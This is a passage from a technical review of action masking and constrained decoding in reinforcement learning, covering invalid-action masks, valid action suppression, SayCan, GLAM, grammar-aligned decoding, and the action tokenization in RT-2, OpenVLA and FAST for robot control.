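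The incorrectly masked agents still learned. On the smallest map they beat the correctly masked agents because they learned to cross the map and harvest more resources there. On the largest map, though, they needed 49% of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for the correctly masked agents. Their policies also changed much more from one update to the next, which PPO is designed to prevent.

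Reinforcement learning for language models often reuses a batch of outputs for several updates. To correct for changes in the policy since it produced the batch, the program multiplies each update by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. Suppose an allowed token has a probability of 0.02 without the mask, and all the allowed tokens together have 0.04. The mask then raises the token's probability to 0.5. If the program records 0.5 for the old policy but computes 0.02 for the current one, the ratio is 0.04 even before the model has changed. Applying the mask in both calculations gives the correct ratio of 1.

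*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes this problem and a fix called Keep Sampling Mask. During training, the software removes the least probable tokens before sampling each token of the model's output. It stores the list of removed tokens and applies the same list to the current model when it computes the update. The report explains that the two policies would otherwise choose from different sets of tokens, which makes the ratio invalid and training unstable. It does not measure the effect of the fix on its own. *Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for computing both probabilities under the same modified policy in a speech generator. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already used masking in language-model training, with a mask of likely tokens taken from an earlier copy of the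 policy.

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests masking in language-model training. The fast software that generates text and the precise software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and Li and colleagues prove that the possible disagreement is largest for rare tokens. In both programs, they mask every token whose probability is less than about two millionths of the top token's. They also prove that masked logits give the right gradient for tokens, as Huang and Ontañón proved for game actions, provided the program treats the mask as fixed during the calculation. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the standard algorithm collapsed early and the masked version stayed stable. Combined with another correction, the mask raised the best score by 26.55%. The experiment compared masking in both programs with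 no masking, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the mask in the update.

These masks remove tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose, whereas a robot's filter may remove the model's most likely choice. Recommendation systems are a closer match, since they must name an item that exists. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) masks every token that can't continue the title of a real item, both in training and in use. Training a recommendation system can still be unstable with a mask. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, also generate items under a mask, and show that common training objectives put no upper limit on the update after a bad result. If the ratio reaches 50, the update is 50 times its normal size, and a few bad samples can dominate a batch.

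*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) generates outputs under a grammar but deliberately leaves this mask out of every probability in the update, because renormalising can make a valid output look likely when the model gave it almost no probability. The method beat the untrained model under the same grammar in all nine combinations of task and model size, by 9.8 points on average. Unlike PPO, it uses no ratio between old and current policies, and an extra term keeps the model close to its original version. This may be why the mismatch between masked generation and unmasked updates did no visible harm. Tuccio and colleagues didn't test a version with the mask in the update, so it's unclear which choice is better.

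### How a useful action disappears before the agent needs it

Huang and Ontañón prove that masking is sound, but their proof doesn't explain why training without a mask goes badly. One reason is that invalid actions waste steps. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) describe a second reason in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*.

An agent might have to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". In the corridor, "descend" does nothing, so each update makes the agent less likely to choose it there. The network uses the same parameters in the corridor and at the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase, which the agent has never visited. By the time the agent arrives, it may almost never try "descend".

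The formal version describes each state by a list of numbers φ(s), its features, and gives each action a list of weights w. The action's logit is the product φ(s)·w. An update that lowers the logit in the corridor does so by changing w, which shifts the logit in every state with similar features. Let K be the total drop in the logit at the unvisited staircase after a number of updates. Then

π(descend | staircase) ≤ exp(−K) / n

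where n is the number of actions. The proof uses the fact that the changes to all the logits in a state add up to zero. When one falls, others rise, and the sum in the softmax denominator never drops below its starting value. With 43 actions, "descend" starts at 1/43, or 0.023, and a total drop of 5.5 leaves it with less than 0.0001.

The bound requires the action to be invalid and strictly worse than the best valid action in every visited state. It also requires the features of the unvisited state to overlap with the average features of the visited ones, with more weight on states where training lowers the action's probability more. The theorem also assumes that all actions start out equally likely and that the features don't change during training.

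The bound falls exponentially as K grows, but K grows more slowly as training goes on, because each step adds to K in proportion to the probability that the action still has in the visited states. The bound therefore falls more slowly than exponentially in the number of training steps, which is how Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decline. In the simplest case, where all states look the same and the action is always equally bad, the bound falls roughly as one over the number of steps, which is still fast enough to matter over millions of steps.

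A common safeguard is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. It guarantees that the probability stays above exp(−r / (β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward, β is the size of the bonus and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. In one of the paper's set-ups, β is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. Even if r is 1, the guaranteed minimum is exp(−10,000), which is too small to offer any protection.

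The experiments used two games. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors, where "descend" works only on a ladder and only after the player has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In a MiniHack level of rooms and corridors, with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door without a mask fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both actions kept a probability of about 0.5 to 1 where they were valid. Another unmasked Craftax run, described in the appendix, also trained the network to predict validity. In that run, the probability of "descend" fell less far, to below 0.001, and recovered sharply after 125 to 150 million frames.

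Suppression delayed learning in these games but didn't prevent it. After a billion steps of Craftax, the unmasked agents scored between 1.6 and 3.5 points less than the masked ones, depending on the type of network. The best unmasked agent reached 43.9 and its masked counterpart 45.6. In a simpler version of the game, one of the three unmasked agents finished slightly ahead. The much larger failures in µRTS probably came more from the difficulty of finding any valid action.

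### What the policy never learns behind a mask

Masking an invalid action sets its gradient to zero, so updates from states where it is invalid don't suppress an action that the agent will need later. But the policy also gets no signal about where the action is invalid. In an empty corridor, for example, the mask removes "descend" before the agent chooses, so no update discourages descending there. In Craftax, agents trained with a mask gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid.

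This matters most for safety when the mask blocks dangerous actions as well as impossible ones. Zabounidis and colleagues define a valid action as both applicable and safe, and their Craftax mask blocks any step into lava. The policy never walks into lava during training but does not learn from the mask to avoid it. A robot trained this way would depend entirely on its filter. If the filter crashed or loaded the wrong list of commands, the policy might well choose the actions the filter had been blocking.

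Huang and Ontañón measured the effect by switching the mask off after training. The agent's return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, where it chose an empty square on about 150 of 200 steps. On the three larger maps, it still scored far higher than the agents trained with penalties. But invalid actions in this game only waste time, and the agent would have lost more of its return if they had also caused damage.

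Zabounidis and colleagues report a sharper drop. On Craftax, agents trained with the true mask scored between 30 and 46 while they had it and −0.9 without it, with all three types of network. In the MiniHack level, scores fell from 0.9 or more to between 0.1 and 0.3.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state what mask the agents received. They come from a comparison in which a learned predictor replaces the true mask, but these agents had no predictor, and the appendix gives this as the reason for their collapse. If the software allowed every action, −0.9 shows how badly the policy does on its own. If the software used the output of an untrained predictor, it would have blocked an arbitrary set of actions, and even a policy that knew all the rules would have failed.

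In Craftax an invalid action has no effect, each achievement earns at least one point, and each lost point of health subtracts 0.1. An agent that lost nine points of health and achieved nothing would get a return of −0.9, and the score hardly varied between runs, so the agent seems to have stood still until it died. A faulty mask is at least as likely an explanation as a policy that had every action available but put nearly all its probability on actions with no effect. A policy that could choose freely among 43 actions would probably collect some wood now and then. Running the same agents with every action allowed would show which explanation is right. Until then, Huang and Ontañón's results are better evidence of what happens when a mask is removed.

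### Learning to predict what is valid

A policy can get the missing signal from a second training task. Zabounidis and colleagues added a small output to the network for each action and trained it to predict whether the true mask would allow that action. The true mask still restricted the policy's actions during training. At test time, the software allowed only actions whose predicted probability of being valid was above 0.5.

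With this predictor, the best Craftax agent scored 43.2 when training gave more weight to mistakes that would change the policy's choices. The score was 21.2 with a standard method that concentrates on hard examples, whichever action they concern.

Zabounidis and colleagues say that using predicted masks lowered the score by 2%, but their baseline is an agent trained without any mask, which scored 43.9. Their own agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with predicted masks, a drop of 11%. Judged by the final score alone, a team that won't have a true mask in deployment could just as well train without one. According to the appendix, training with the true mask didn't produce a better predictor either. The method does make the start of training more stable, and it provides an explicit record of which actions the system classifies as valid, which a person can inspect and correct.

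The predictor was about 99% accurate, but a predictor that called every action invalid would be right 81% to 88% of the time, because only 5 to 8 of the 43 actions are valid at a typical moment. With 43 predictions per step, a 1% error rate means about one mistake every two or three steps. That is good enough for a game, but a robot with such a filter is no longer guaranteed to stay within a fixed set of commands.

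Other researchers have learned masks without a complete set of rules. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 system by Zahavy and others that learned to predict invalid actions from the environment's error signals, and a 2024 system that learned masks for a robot stacking goods on pallets. The paper's own method estimates how much each action would change the next state and masks those with little effect. Such a mask can speed up exploration, but it would not block most dangerous actions, since they usually change the state a great deal.

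### From single actions to strings of tokens

The proof that masked gradients are sound also applies to a language model that writes commands one token at a time. The state is the prompt, the images and the tokens written so far, and each new token is an action. The same mask must still be used both when sampling tokens and when computing the update, at least for algorithms that use the ratio of new to old policy probabilities.

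Training computes the gradient for the policy that masks one token at a time. As Tuccio and colleagues point out, this policy differs from the model's own distribution restricted to valid commands. The fruit-salad robot would choose "open fridge" 60% of the time if the model were restricted to complete valid commands, but only 33% of the time with the token filter. Reinforcement learning can correct this distortion because the reward depends on the commands that the filtered model produces.

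It is less clear whether suppression affects language models. They start with strong preferences rather than equal probabilities, and Zabounidis and colleagues tested only game-playing networks with at most 43 actions. The mechanism is still plausible, because the same parameters score "fridge" after "pick", where it is invalid, and after "open", where it is valid. A model that gets poor results from "pick fridge" might therefore become less likely to write "open fridge".

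Suppression could also happen with a filter that checks only whether commands are well-formed, like the household robot's. Because each failed attempt lowers the reward, the model could become very unlikely to choose a rarely applicable skill before the robot first needs it. Researchers could check this by recording each skill's probability when it first applies, as Zabounidis and colleagues did for game actions.

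These studies also don't show how a language model trained with a filter behaves when the filter is removed. Szot and colleagues compared training with and without a filter, which is a different test. Without the filter, a pretrained model might do better than the game agents, since its prompt can still list the commands. GrammarRL leaves the mask out of the update, but the model learns very little from this about which first tokens are invalid. GrammarRL scores each output relative to the others for the same input, so the advantages in a group add up to zero. Outputs with a positive advantage lower the logit of an invalid first token, and those with a negative advantage raise it by the same total amount. At later tokens, the outputs have diverged, so these effects cancel only partly. Tuccio and colleagues kept the grammar on in all their tests, so they didn't measure how often the trained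 model would produce valid output without it.

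## Scoring a fixed list of commands: text games, SayCan and GLAM

A token filter restricts a command while the model is writing it. When the set of commands is small enough to list, software can instead compute the model's score for each complete command and choose one based on the scores. Researchers used this method in text adventure games and on a real robot before token filters became common in robot learning. Both methods always produce a command from the list, but they can choose different ones.

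### Typed commands in text adventures

A text adventure describes a scene in words, and the player types a command, such as "open mailbox". *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, software that lets a program play these games and receive the game's points as reward. *TALES* (2025), a suite of text games, includes 54 games from Jericho.

The classic text game *Zork I* recognises 697 words. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that perhaps 100 million of these are grammatical, and that only about a hundred would change anything in the game at a given moment.

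Templates reduce the number of possible commands. A template is a command with up to two blanks, such as "put _ in _", which the agent picks and then fills with words. With 200 templates and 700 words, there are 200 × 700², or 98 million, possible commands. That is still far too many to explore by trial and error, and most of them are nonsense. The template agent in the Jericho study scored templates and words separately, so it could produce a command like "take north" from parts that might each be a good choice on their own.

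Jericho can also list the commands that work at the current point in the game, which it calls valid. It saves the game, fills every template with the objects present, and runs each command, reloading the saved game before trying the next one. A command goes on the list if it changes the game's internal record of objects and places. In a *Zork I* room with ten objects, a single list could take up to 23,700 trials. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) notes that this makes the games much slower. The list can also miss a command whose effect shows up only in other parts of the game's memory.

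Across 32 games, an agent that chose from this list averaged 10.7% of the maximum score. The template agent averaged 6.1%, although its training also made it more likely to choose templates and words from the same list. A program that picked at random from 11 common commands averaged 1.8%.

Most games and robots don't come with such a list, but a language model can propose one. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on transcripts of people playing several hundred other games. At each step their model, CALM, proposes 30 commands, and a second network learns from the game's points which one to choose. Without training on the transcripts, GPT-2 didn't produce commands that the games could parse.

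CALM averaged 9.4% on 28 games, and the paper gives 13.0% for the agent with Jericho's list. The real gap is probably smaller, because for four of the games the paper gives that agent the score that Hausknecht and colleagues reported for their template agent, which did better than the list agent on those games. With the list agent's own scores, its average is about 11.4%.

In eight games CALM beat both of the agents that relied on Jericho's list. Yao and colleagues suggest that CALM leaves out commands that would work but no person would type, such as "throw egg at sword". But CALM's 30 proposals contained only about 40% of the applicable commands, and many of its proposals didn't work. The researchers added a classifier that used the game's replies to discard commands that had failed. A list written by a language model is therefore useful for exploration, but the commands on it aren't guaranteed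 to work.

### What a supplied list gives away

A list of applicable commands contains information about the situation. If "unlock box" is on it, there must be a locked box nearby. The list also leaves the agent with a much smaller problem, since it only has to remember which of a few options worked last time.

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested whether agents given Jericho's list need to understand the words. They replaced every description and command with a fixed random vector, so that "open window" was no more similar to "open door" than to any other text. The agent could still recognize situations and commands it had seen before, but not what they meant. On 12 games, this agent averaged 25% of the maximum score, compared with 21% for the same agent with the real text. It did worse in only one game, *Zork I*. When the researchers varied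 the games' random events between episodes, both agents averaged about 17%.

In another version, the agent saw the real commands but only the name of its location instead of the full description. Its best scores during training were nearly as high as the original agent's (35% against 38%), but its final average fell to 12%. The wording of the commands apparently helped it find good moves by chance, but without the details of the scene, it couldn't recognise the same situation later and repeat those moves.

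These agents trained and played on the same game, so memorising was a good strategy. Memorising would help much less in Szot and colleagues' household experiment, where the robot had to follow new instructions in new houses and did much worse when digits replaced words. A good score with a supplied list is evidence of understanding only if the test contains situations that the agent couldn't have memorised.

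For robots, it matters a great deal whether the software lists well-formed skills or applicable ones. The well-formed skills are the same in every room, while a list of applicable skills reveals which doors are open and what is in the gripper, so the software has to get that information first. Jericho finds the applicable commands by trying every candidate and reloading the game. A robot can't drop a plate as a test and then undo it, so it has to estimate which skills are applicable.

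### SayCan: multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a system that combined a list of skills with such an estimate to control a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen at Google. Its language model, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters but received only text, so information about the scene had to come from elsewhere. Later models that take camera images have less need for a separate source, but SayCan remains a clear example of how to score a list.

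For each skill, the software multiplies two probabilities:

score(skill) = p(ℓ | i) · p(c | s, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the skill's description, such as "pick up the sponge", and i is the person's instruction together with the steps chosen so far. The first factor is the probability that the language model gives to the description as the next step. The second is the estimated probability that the robot will complete the skill (c) from the current state s. Multiplying them assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with the probability given by the language model. The robot carries out the skill with the highest score, the software adds its description to i, and the process repeats until "done" has the highest score.

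The estimate of success comes from reinforcement learning. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, its expected reward is its probability of success. Ahn and colleagues trained a network to predict this value from camera images, but used it only for picking things up. They rescaled its output so that 0.2 or less counted as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. The estimate for driving somewhere depended on distance, on a scale of 100 metres, so any destination in a kitchen would have scored close to 1. They fixed the estimate for putting something down at 1, because they found that the language model already placed this step after picking something up. "Done" got 0.1, so that the robot would stop if nothing else was feasible.

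In the fruit-salad example, the language model's probabilities for "pick apple", "pick plum" and "open fridge" were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.045. Suppose the fridge is already open, so opening it has an estimated 0.1 chance of success, and the apple is in view, so picking it has an estimated 0.9 chance. The scores are then 0.018 for the apple and 0.0045 for the fridge, and the robot reaches for the apple. An estimate of exactly zero rules a skill out, as a mask would. Any estimate between zero and one lowers the skill's score but doesn't rule it out.

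Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions, and human raters judged whether each plan would carry out the instruction. Eleven depended heavily on the current situation. For example, the robot might be told to put a coke on the counter when it was already holding the can. The table gives the share of plans judged correct in a copy of the kitchen.

| Method | All instructions | Instructions that depend on the situation |
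|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 84% | 64% |
| Listed skills scored by the language model alone | 67% | 18% |
| Free text mapped to the nearest skill | 74% | 36% |

In the table, grounding the model in this way halves the error rate of the language model alone, from 33% to 16%. This is a smaller gain than the near doubling of performance claimed in the paper's introduction. The gain is much larger on the eleven situation-dependent instructions.

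The robot did not always complete tasks it had planned correctly. It completed 74% of the tasks in the copy of the kitchen. In the real kitchen, it planned 81% correctly but completed only 60%. The authors attributed 35% of errors to wrong estimates of success and the rest to the language model. The system also could not react well when a skill failed despite a high estimated chance of success. SayCan therefore guarantees that commands are well-formed but only makes them more likely to be applicable.

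### Writing freely and mapping to the nearest skill

The last row of the table represents the approach in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, from earlier in 2022. A large model such as GPT-3 writes each step of a plan as free text, and a smaller model, Sentence-RoBERTa, translates the step into an allowed action with a similar meaning. The version that Ahn and colleagues tested turns the free text and every skill description into vectors and picks the skill whose vector is closest in direction to the text's vector.

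This did better than scoring the list with the language model alone, possibly because those scores depend on exact wording. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling or the wrong article, such as "a" instead of "an", could distort a skill's score. A comparison of meanings is less sensitive to such details.

One drawback of this method is that it returns the nearest skill even when none is a good match. If the model writes "use the vacuum cleaner" and the robot has no such skill, the software might return "go to the table". Unlike a token filter, however, this method leaves a record of what the model originally wrote, and a designer could reject any match below some level of similarity. Another drawback is that the method produces no probabilities for the other skills, so it can't be combined with estimates of success as in SayCan.

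*Grounded Decoding* (2023) applies SayCan's multiplication to each token instead of each whole command. It multiplies the language model's probability for a token by a score from a second model that has information about the robot's surroundings, so the software doesn't have to list and score every command. A token filter is the special case in which the second score is always zero or one. However, the second model has to score unfinished commands. It can estimate the chance that "pick up the sponge" will succeed, but it can score "pick" alone only by accounting for the ways the command might continue.

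### GLAM: training the model on its scores

SayCan left the language model's weights unchanged. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) introduced GLAM, a method that trains the model itself to choose from a list of commands. The environment was a text version of the grid game BabyAI, in which the agent reads descriptions such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward". The agent has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle.

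For each command a, the software multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get P_LM(a), then divides by the total for the whole list:

π(a) = P_LM(a) / Σ_b P_LM(b)

The sum is over every command b on the list. The paper gives the formula as a softmax of the logarithms, which is equivalent except for what looks like a misprint in the denominator. PPO then trains the model on the rewards, as it did for the household robot.

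The model was Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters. Before training, it completed 11% of a mixed set of tasks, no better than an agent choosing commands at random (15%), even though it could only choose from the list. With training, it reached 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. Two other agents that read the same text, one of them the kind used in Jericho, were still below 20% after 1.5 million steps.

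Those averages overstate the trained model's ability, because easy tasks finish sooner and so are counted more often. The model mastered going to an object and picking one up. But it completed only about a fifth of the two-part instructions, such as picking up one object and then going to another, and it never learned to unlock a door reliably.

Carta and colleagues also added useless commands, such as "sleep" and "think", to the list. Going from three commands to nine didn't slow the language model's learning, but it did slow the other agents'. The language model probably gave the useless commands little probability from the start. This is further evidence that choosing from a longer list is easier for a pretrained model than the number of options suggests. Replacing the word scores with a new output layer removed much of the language model's advantage. That version needed about 250,000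 steps to overtake networks with no pretraining.

The trained model depended heavily on the exact names of the commands. When the researchers replaced them with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success fell from 89% to 12%. According to the appendix, new names for the objects made little difference, though the main text reports a 13% drop for invented names. An engineer who renames a robot's skills after training could therefore ruin the policy, even if every new command is well-formed and means the same as the old one.

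### The cost of a longer list

GLAM runs the language model once per command at every step. With six commands and 32 copies of the environment running in parallel, each step takes 192 runs. Carta and colleagues used four copies of the model on eight A100 graphics processors. All their experiments together took 18,880 processor-hours, or more than two years on a single processor. With the household robot's 70 skills, each step would take 2,240 runs, and Jericho's 98 million template commands are far too many to score this way. Carta and colleagues name the amount of computation as a main limitation of the method.

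Much of the computation can be avoided when commands share their beginnings. One run of the model after "pick" gives the probability of every possible next word, including "apple" and "plum". For a list of 10,000 commands made from 50 verbs and 200 objects, with one token per word, software that follows the prefix tree needs 51 runs to score the whole list, one for the first word and one after each verb. A token filter needs two runs, because it follows only one path. If plans can be any length, however, the list is infinite, and sharing runs can't make it possible to score every plan.

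### Token masks and whole commands give different answers

The token filter takes less computation because it fixes each word before the next is scored, and this changes the result. With the filter, the fruit-salad robot was most likely to choose "pick apple". GLAM's formula divides each command's probability by the total for the list, 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.075, which makes "open fridge" the most likely choice, at 0.045 / 0.075 = 60%.

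| Command | Model alone | Product of Z along its path | With the filter | Scored as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick apple | 0.02 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| pick plum | 0.01 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| open fridge | 0.045 | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The last column is the model's distribution conditioned on validity, which is how often the robot would choose each command if the model wrote freely and the software threw away everything that wasn't on the list. Conditioning divides every command's probability by the same number, so it keeps their ratios. The filter divides each command's probability by the product of the Z values along its own path, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at a step. After "pick", the model mostly chooses "knife", which isn't allowed, so Z is small and the filter inflates the probabilities of commands that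 start with "pick".

Put another way, the filter compares "pick" and "open" by how likely each word is, without considering how likely the model is to finish it in an allowed way. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the missing quantity, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024 under the name expected future grammaticality. For a partial output w₁…wᵢ, it is the probability c(w₁…wᵢ) that the model, writing freely from there, would end with a valid output. The correct probability of the next token is

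p*(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) = p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) · c(w₁…wᵢ) / c(w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

In the example, c is 0.3 after "pick", 0.9 after "open" and 0.075 at the start. "Pick" therefore has probability 0.10 × 0.3 / 0.075 = 0.4, and "open" has probability 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.075 = 0.6. A token filter in effect replaces c with 1 whenever any valid ending exists, however unlikely, and then renormalises.

Both methods allow the same commands. The difference between them affects which of those commands the robot chooses.

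### Correcting the filter, and what it costs

Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling from the correct distribution. For a short list, the prefix tree gives c exactly, which solves the problem. A large grammar allows too many possible endings to add up all their probabilities, so every method has to trade accuracy for time.

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling: the model writes freely, and the software discards its outputs until one is valid. The model in the fruit-salad example writes a valid command 7.5% of the time, so this takes about 13 attempts on average. If "pick" and "open" were a thousand times less likely, it would take about 13,000.

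According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), Park and colleagues' own algorithm, ASAp, records every rejected output and subtracts its probability, so the same mistake can't occur twice. For example, after the model has written "pick knife" once, the weight of "pick" falls from 0.10 to 0.03. With enough samples, the distribution becomes exact. But where most possible outputs are invalid, the number of mistakes to discover grows exponentially with output length, and ASAp does little better than rejection sampling.

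Other methods start from the filter's valid outputs and correct for the bias afterwards. One generates several commands behind the filter and weights each by its product of Z values, which the software has already computed. In the example, "open fridge" gets three times the weight of the other two, which restores the correct ratios. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* uses a method based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that improve a sample by repeated random changes. In a simple version, the software holds one valid command, generates another behind the filter, and decides at random whether to switch. It always accepts a switch from "pick apple" to "open fridge", and accepts the reverse a third of the time. The robot has a valid command at every stage, and the software's choices get closer to the correct distribution the longer the process runs.

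*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) does most of its computation before the robot is in use. It collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, runs them through the parser that computes the masks, and trains a small correction that depends on the parser's current position. This takes little computation at run time, but it is approximate because it ignores details of the text that the grammar doesn't track. That could be a serious omission on a robot, since whether "pick" is likely to lead to "knife" depends on the request and on what is on the counter, neither of which changes the parser's position.

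A robot that only needs the single best command doesn't have to sample. Beam search keeps several partial commands and compares them by their original probabilities, without renormalising. With a beam width of two, it would keep both "pick" and "open" in the example, then choose "open fridge" (probability 0.045 against 0.02).

### When the distortion matters for a robot

The distortion is small when the model gives nearly all its probability to allowed commands, because every Z is then close to 1. This is probably true of most models trained on many examples of a robot's commands. There is no distortion if each command is a single token, or if commands differ only in their last token.

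It is largest when the filter removes the command the model scored highest, which is what a safety filter is meant to do. If a designer takes "pick knife" off the list, the model still writes "pick", as it would have before, and then has to finish with some other object. A robot could end up grabbing something else on the counter even though the model's best remaining option was to open the fridge or to stop. Even a model that had never written a malformed command would have the same problem if it were trained with "pick knife" on the list and the command were removed later.

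Conditioning on validity is not always better, though. It keeps the model's preferences among the allowed commands, which may be poor, as they were with the untrained Flan-T5. Like a filter, it also hides how little total probability the model gave the allowed commands.

Reinforcement learning with the filter in place can remove the distortion, since the filtered policy can represent any distribution over the allowed commands. Tuccio and colleagues have some evidence that training can work better than correcting the samples. They compared their trained model, which produced one output per input, with methods that generated ten and reweighted or reranked them. On the Gloss task, the trained model scored about 0.55. The untrained model constrained by the grammar scored 0.34, and none of the sampling methods did meaningfully better. But training also changed which outputs the model was likely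 to produce before filtering, so the gain doesn't show how much of the original problem was distortion.

When two commands earn the same reward, training on reward alone does not correct their order. Many training methods also penalize moving away from the original model, as in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024), and this penalty can settle such cases. Its effect depends on whether the software applies the token mask to the original model as well as to the policy. In the fruit-salad example with no reward, if the original model is left unmasked, the best policy is 0.27, 0.13 and 0.60, which is the correct distribution. If the original model is masked too, the best policy is 0.44, 0.22 and 0.33, and training preserves the distortion.

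## Motor commands as tokens: RT-2, FAST and models without action tokens

The household robot chose from 70 skills, and other software moved the arm. Many newer models control the arm themselves. Researchers call them vision-language-action models because they take camera images and an instruction and produce motion. Some produce the motion as tokens, which a filter can mask, and others produce it without using tokens.

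### A token for every bin

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained two of Google's image-and-text models to write each movement as eight whole numbers. The first number can end the episode, the next six give the hand's shift along and rotation around three axes, and the last gives the opening of the gripper. (The paper's sample output has only seven numbers.) The range of each of the seven motion values is divided into 256 equal bins, and the model writes the bin's number. One of the models, PaLI-X, already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so bin 128 became the token "128". In the other, PaLM-E, the researchers overwrote the 256 least used tokens to represent the bins.

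RT-2 was trained on questions about web images as well as robot data, so it can still answer in words. The software therefore samples only valid action tokens when the prompt asks for a robot action, and samples from the whole vocabulary for ordinary questions. The filter needs no prefix tree for the motion values, because any bin can follow any other.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open 7-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. The model uses the same 256 bins but leaves out the number that ends the episode, so a command is seven tokens long. It sets the range of each dimension from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so that a few extreme movements don't make every bin wider. The tokenizer of its base model, Llama 2, has only 100 spare tokens, so the researchers overwrote the last 256 tokens in the vocabulary.

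### What happens when OpenVLA writes a word

OpenVLA's paper describes no output mask, and its published code doesn't check whether a token stands for an action. The decoder in Hugging Face's *modeling prismatic* turns every token into a bin by arithmetic. It subtracts the token's number from the vocabulary size, subtracts one more, and clips the result to the range of valid bins:

bin = clip(32,000 − token − 1, 0, 254)

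Action tokens have the highest numbers in the vocabulary. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a software library that includes a copy of this scheme, the values −1, 0 and 1 become tokens 31,999, 31,872 and 31,744. Ordinary words have lower numbers. For example, the first token of "pick apple" is 5,839. Subtracting this from 31,999 gives 26,160, which the code clips to 254, the top bin. Every ordinary word therefore becomes a movement close to the upper limit for its dimension. If the model wrote a seven-token sentence, the arm would shift and turn by nearly the maximum in every direction at once, and no error message would appear.

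The code also takes the last seven tokens of the whole sequence, including the prompt. If the model stopped before producing seven tokens, the code would read some of the prompt as part of the movement.

This is probably rare. OpenVLA's training scores the model only on action tokens, and its developers kept training until it predicted more than 95% of them correctly. If the software always takes the most probable token, a word reaches the arm only when it is more probable than every one of the 256 action tokens. A fuller copy of the code, *openvla-7b / modeling_prismatic.py* on Hugging Face, calls the generation function without a mask, although whoever runs the model could pass one in. A fixed mask that allows only the 256 action tokens would remove the problem and take a few lines of code.

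### Seventy-two quadrillion commands

Seven dimensions with 256 bins each make 256⁷ = 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ commands, and all of them are well-formed. (OpenVLA's code has only 255 distinct values per dimension, because the two lowest-numbered action tokens both decode to the top bin, which makes 7.0 × 10¹⁶.)

A filter on form limits the range of each number, which has some value for safety. If the largest shift is 10 centimetres, no single command can swing the arm across the table, but ten in a row can. A command to lower the hand by 3.5 centimetres is harmless in open air but breaks a glass 2 centimetres below, and the filter would allow it in both cases. In OpenVLA, the decoder's clipping already limits the range, so a mask would add nothing to that limit.

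To rule out collisions, software also needs the positions of the hand and the obstacles and, as in SafeDec, a prediction of where each command will move the robot.

### FAST: compressing motion into fewer tokens

Binning works better for robots that receive commands at a low rate than at a high one. A two-armed robot that folds shirts has 14 dimensions of movement and receives 50 commands a second, so one second of motion takes 700 tokens. Consecutive commands are also nearly identical. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed in *FAST*, using a toy problem, that a model trained on such a sequence can end up copying the first value repeatedly. Their policies with binned actions made no progress on folding shirts or clearing a table.

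FAST compresses a stretch of motion, usually one second long, before turning it into tokens. It uses the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, to rewrite a series of numbers as a sum of waves. The slow waves describe the overall shape of the movement, and the fast ones describe its sudden jerks.

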